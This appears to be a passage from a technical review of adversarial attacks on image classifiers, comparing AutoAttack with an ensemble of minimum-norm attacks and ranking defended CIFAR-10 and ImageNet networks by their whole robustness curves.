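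Sheatsley and colleagues blame the saliency map, because replacing it with DeepFool's step rule or the plain gradient almost always helped. But when they scored attacks over the whole curve, they recommended JSMA's map over DeepFool's for L0 attacks on MNIST. The two findings may be compatible, because an attack that needs many pixels for the last 1% of images can still be strong on the other 99%. The same kind of threshold gave DeepFool and FAB an infinite budget under L2 because they never got accuracy below 1%, even though their curves on MNIST fell almost vertically.

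Random starts helped overall but were unsuited to L0, because a random perturbation changes nearly every pixel and uses up most of the attack's L0 budget before its first step. Across all norms, random starts did better in 51 of the 83 statistically significant comparisons.

Sheatsley and colleagues also included computing time in the budget. They scored each adversarial example by its Lp distance plus θ times the time needed to make it, and varied θ from 0 to 2. Counting time barely changed the ranking of attacks under L∞ but changed the ranking under L0 a great deal. JSMA-style attacks are among those hurt most by counting time, because they compute a derivative for every class.

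### AutoAttack and its cost

AutoAttack, the usual test for defended networks, runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack, in that order.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it at one chosen ε. Images that fall early skip the remaining attacks, so the number of queries depends on how robust the network is. Scionis and colleagues measured 30 defended networks and found a range from 183 queries per image, for a network that lost all its accuracy under L∞, to 7,566, for one that kept 77.1% accuracy under L2. Their figures roughly fit a rule of 195 queries plus 96 for every percentage point of robust accuracy. An image that falls to the first attack therefore takes about 200 queries, and one that survives all four takes close to 10,000.

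Most of the computation in an AutoAttack run thus goes into images that it never breaks, as with plain PGD.

### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues wanted an ensemble of attacks that gives the whole robustness curve, rather than one point on it, using an amount of computation known in advance. They ran seven minimum-norm attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences, using 1,000 images for each. They repeated most attacks from five random starts and also aimed them at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run had at most 1,000 queries, and they recorded the best perturbation every ten queries to see what each attack would have achieved with fewer.

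They then used 17 of the networks to decide how to divide a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, and tested the three resulting ensembles on the 13 held-out networks. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a user can extend a finished run. The average score on the held-out networks was within 0.4 points of the average on the other 17, which suggests that the division does not depend much on the particular networks.

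The comparison with AutoAttack used the standard limits for each norm. On CIFAR-10 these are 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞, and on ImageNet they are 3 for L2 and 4/255 for L∞. Scionis and colleagues also scored AutoAttack over the whole curve by running it at ten values of ε and joining the results with straight lines. The table covers the 13 held-out networks, and "wins or ties" counts the networks where the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

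| Norm | Average curve score, 4,000 queries | Average curve score, 12,000 queries | Wins or ties on the curve | Wins or ties at the standard limit | Average accuracy left, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 97.1 | 99.3 | no comparison | no comparison | – |
| L1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 99.3 | 99.6 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

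The ensemble's clearest gain over AutoAttack is under L2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy at the standard limit, and the 12,000-query ensemble left 15.5%. Even the 4,000-query ensemble kept up with AutoAttack, and on the most robust CIFAR-10 networks it used fewer queries than AutoAttack, which took 6,000 to 7,000. On weak networks the ensemble takes more computation than AutoAttack because it uses its full query budget on every image. AutoAttack needed 372 queries on one ImageNet network that kept only 2.2% of its accuracy.

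Under L∞ at the standard limit, AutoAttack was stronger than the ensemble on eight of the 13 networks, including all five ImageNet networks, by at most 0.9 points. The ensemble won on one network and tied on four, one of them at 0% accuracy. The ensemble was meant to lower the whole curve, so a small loss at one limit is not surprising. Scionis and colleagues suggest that attacks under L∞ are already close to their ceiling, since most work on attack and defence has used this norm.

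The curve comparison slightly favours the ensemble because it draws AutoAttack's robustness curve as straight lines between measured points. Where the true curve dips below a line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The ensemble's curve needs no interpolation, because a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image. On several L∞ networks the scores differ by a tenth of a point or less, so the interpolation could decide some of the ten wins or ties.

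AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so it can also test defences that mask their gradients. All seven attacks in the ensemble's pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensemble would make such defences look too robust.

AutoAttack has no L0 version, so the L0 row can be compared only with the best result from the same pool. Sigma-zero received 3,200 of the first 4,000 L0 queries, three quarters of them for random restarts. The 2022 finding that random starts waste an L0 budget seems not to apply here, because Scionis and colleagues draw the starting perturbations from within an L0 limit and sigma-zero can set unneeded changes back to zero as it runs. PDPGD received most of the remaining queries after the researchers replaced its thresholding step with one that produces sparser changes. The standard version scored only 39.3 in AttackBench.

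### Ranking defences by the whole curve

The same areas can rank defences. Scionis and colleagues define an ideal defence that uses, for each image, the network that needed the largest perturbation. They score each real defence by its area as a percentage of the ideal one's. Good results under one norm are weak evidence of good results under another. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences, a network trained against L∞ came first under L∞, with 87.7%, but thirteenth under L0, with 36.0%. A network trained against sparse changes came first under L0, with 72.2%, but eighteenth under L∞, with 13.5%.

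Rankings at a single ε are less stable. When the researchers varied ε under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Some movement is inevitable, because the order mostly reflects ordinary accuracy at a tiny ε, and every network's accuracy is close to zero at a huge ε. Under L∞, the researchers found only one pair of defences that swapped places beyond the standard limit, so the usual L∞ leaderboards are probably less affected than the L2 ones.

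Comparing curves can also save computation. More queries can only find smaller perturbations, so a network's measured curve never rises as the budget grows. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, it will still be lower after 12,000, so the other 8,000 queries are unnecessary. Scionis and colleagues show one such case under L∞. When the two curves are close after 4,000 queries, the tester has to continue.
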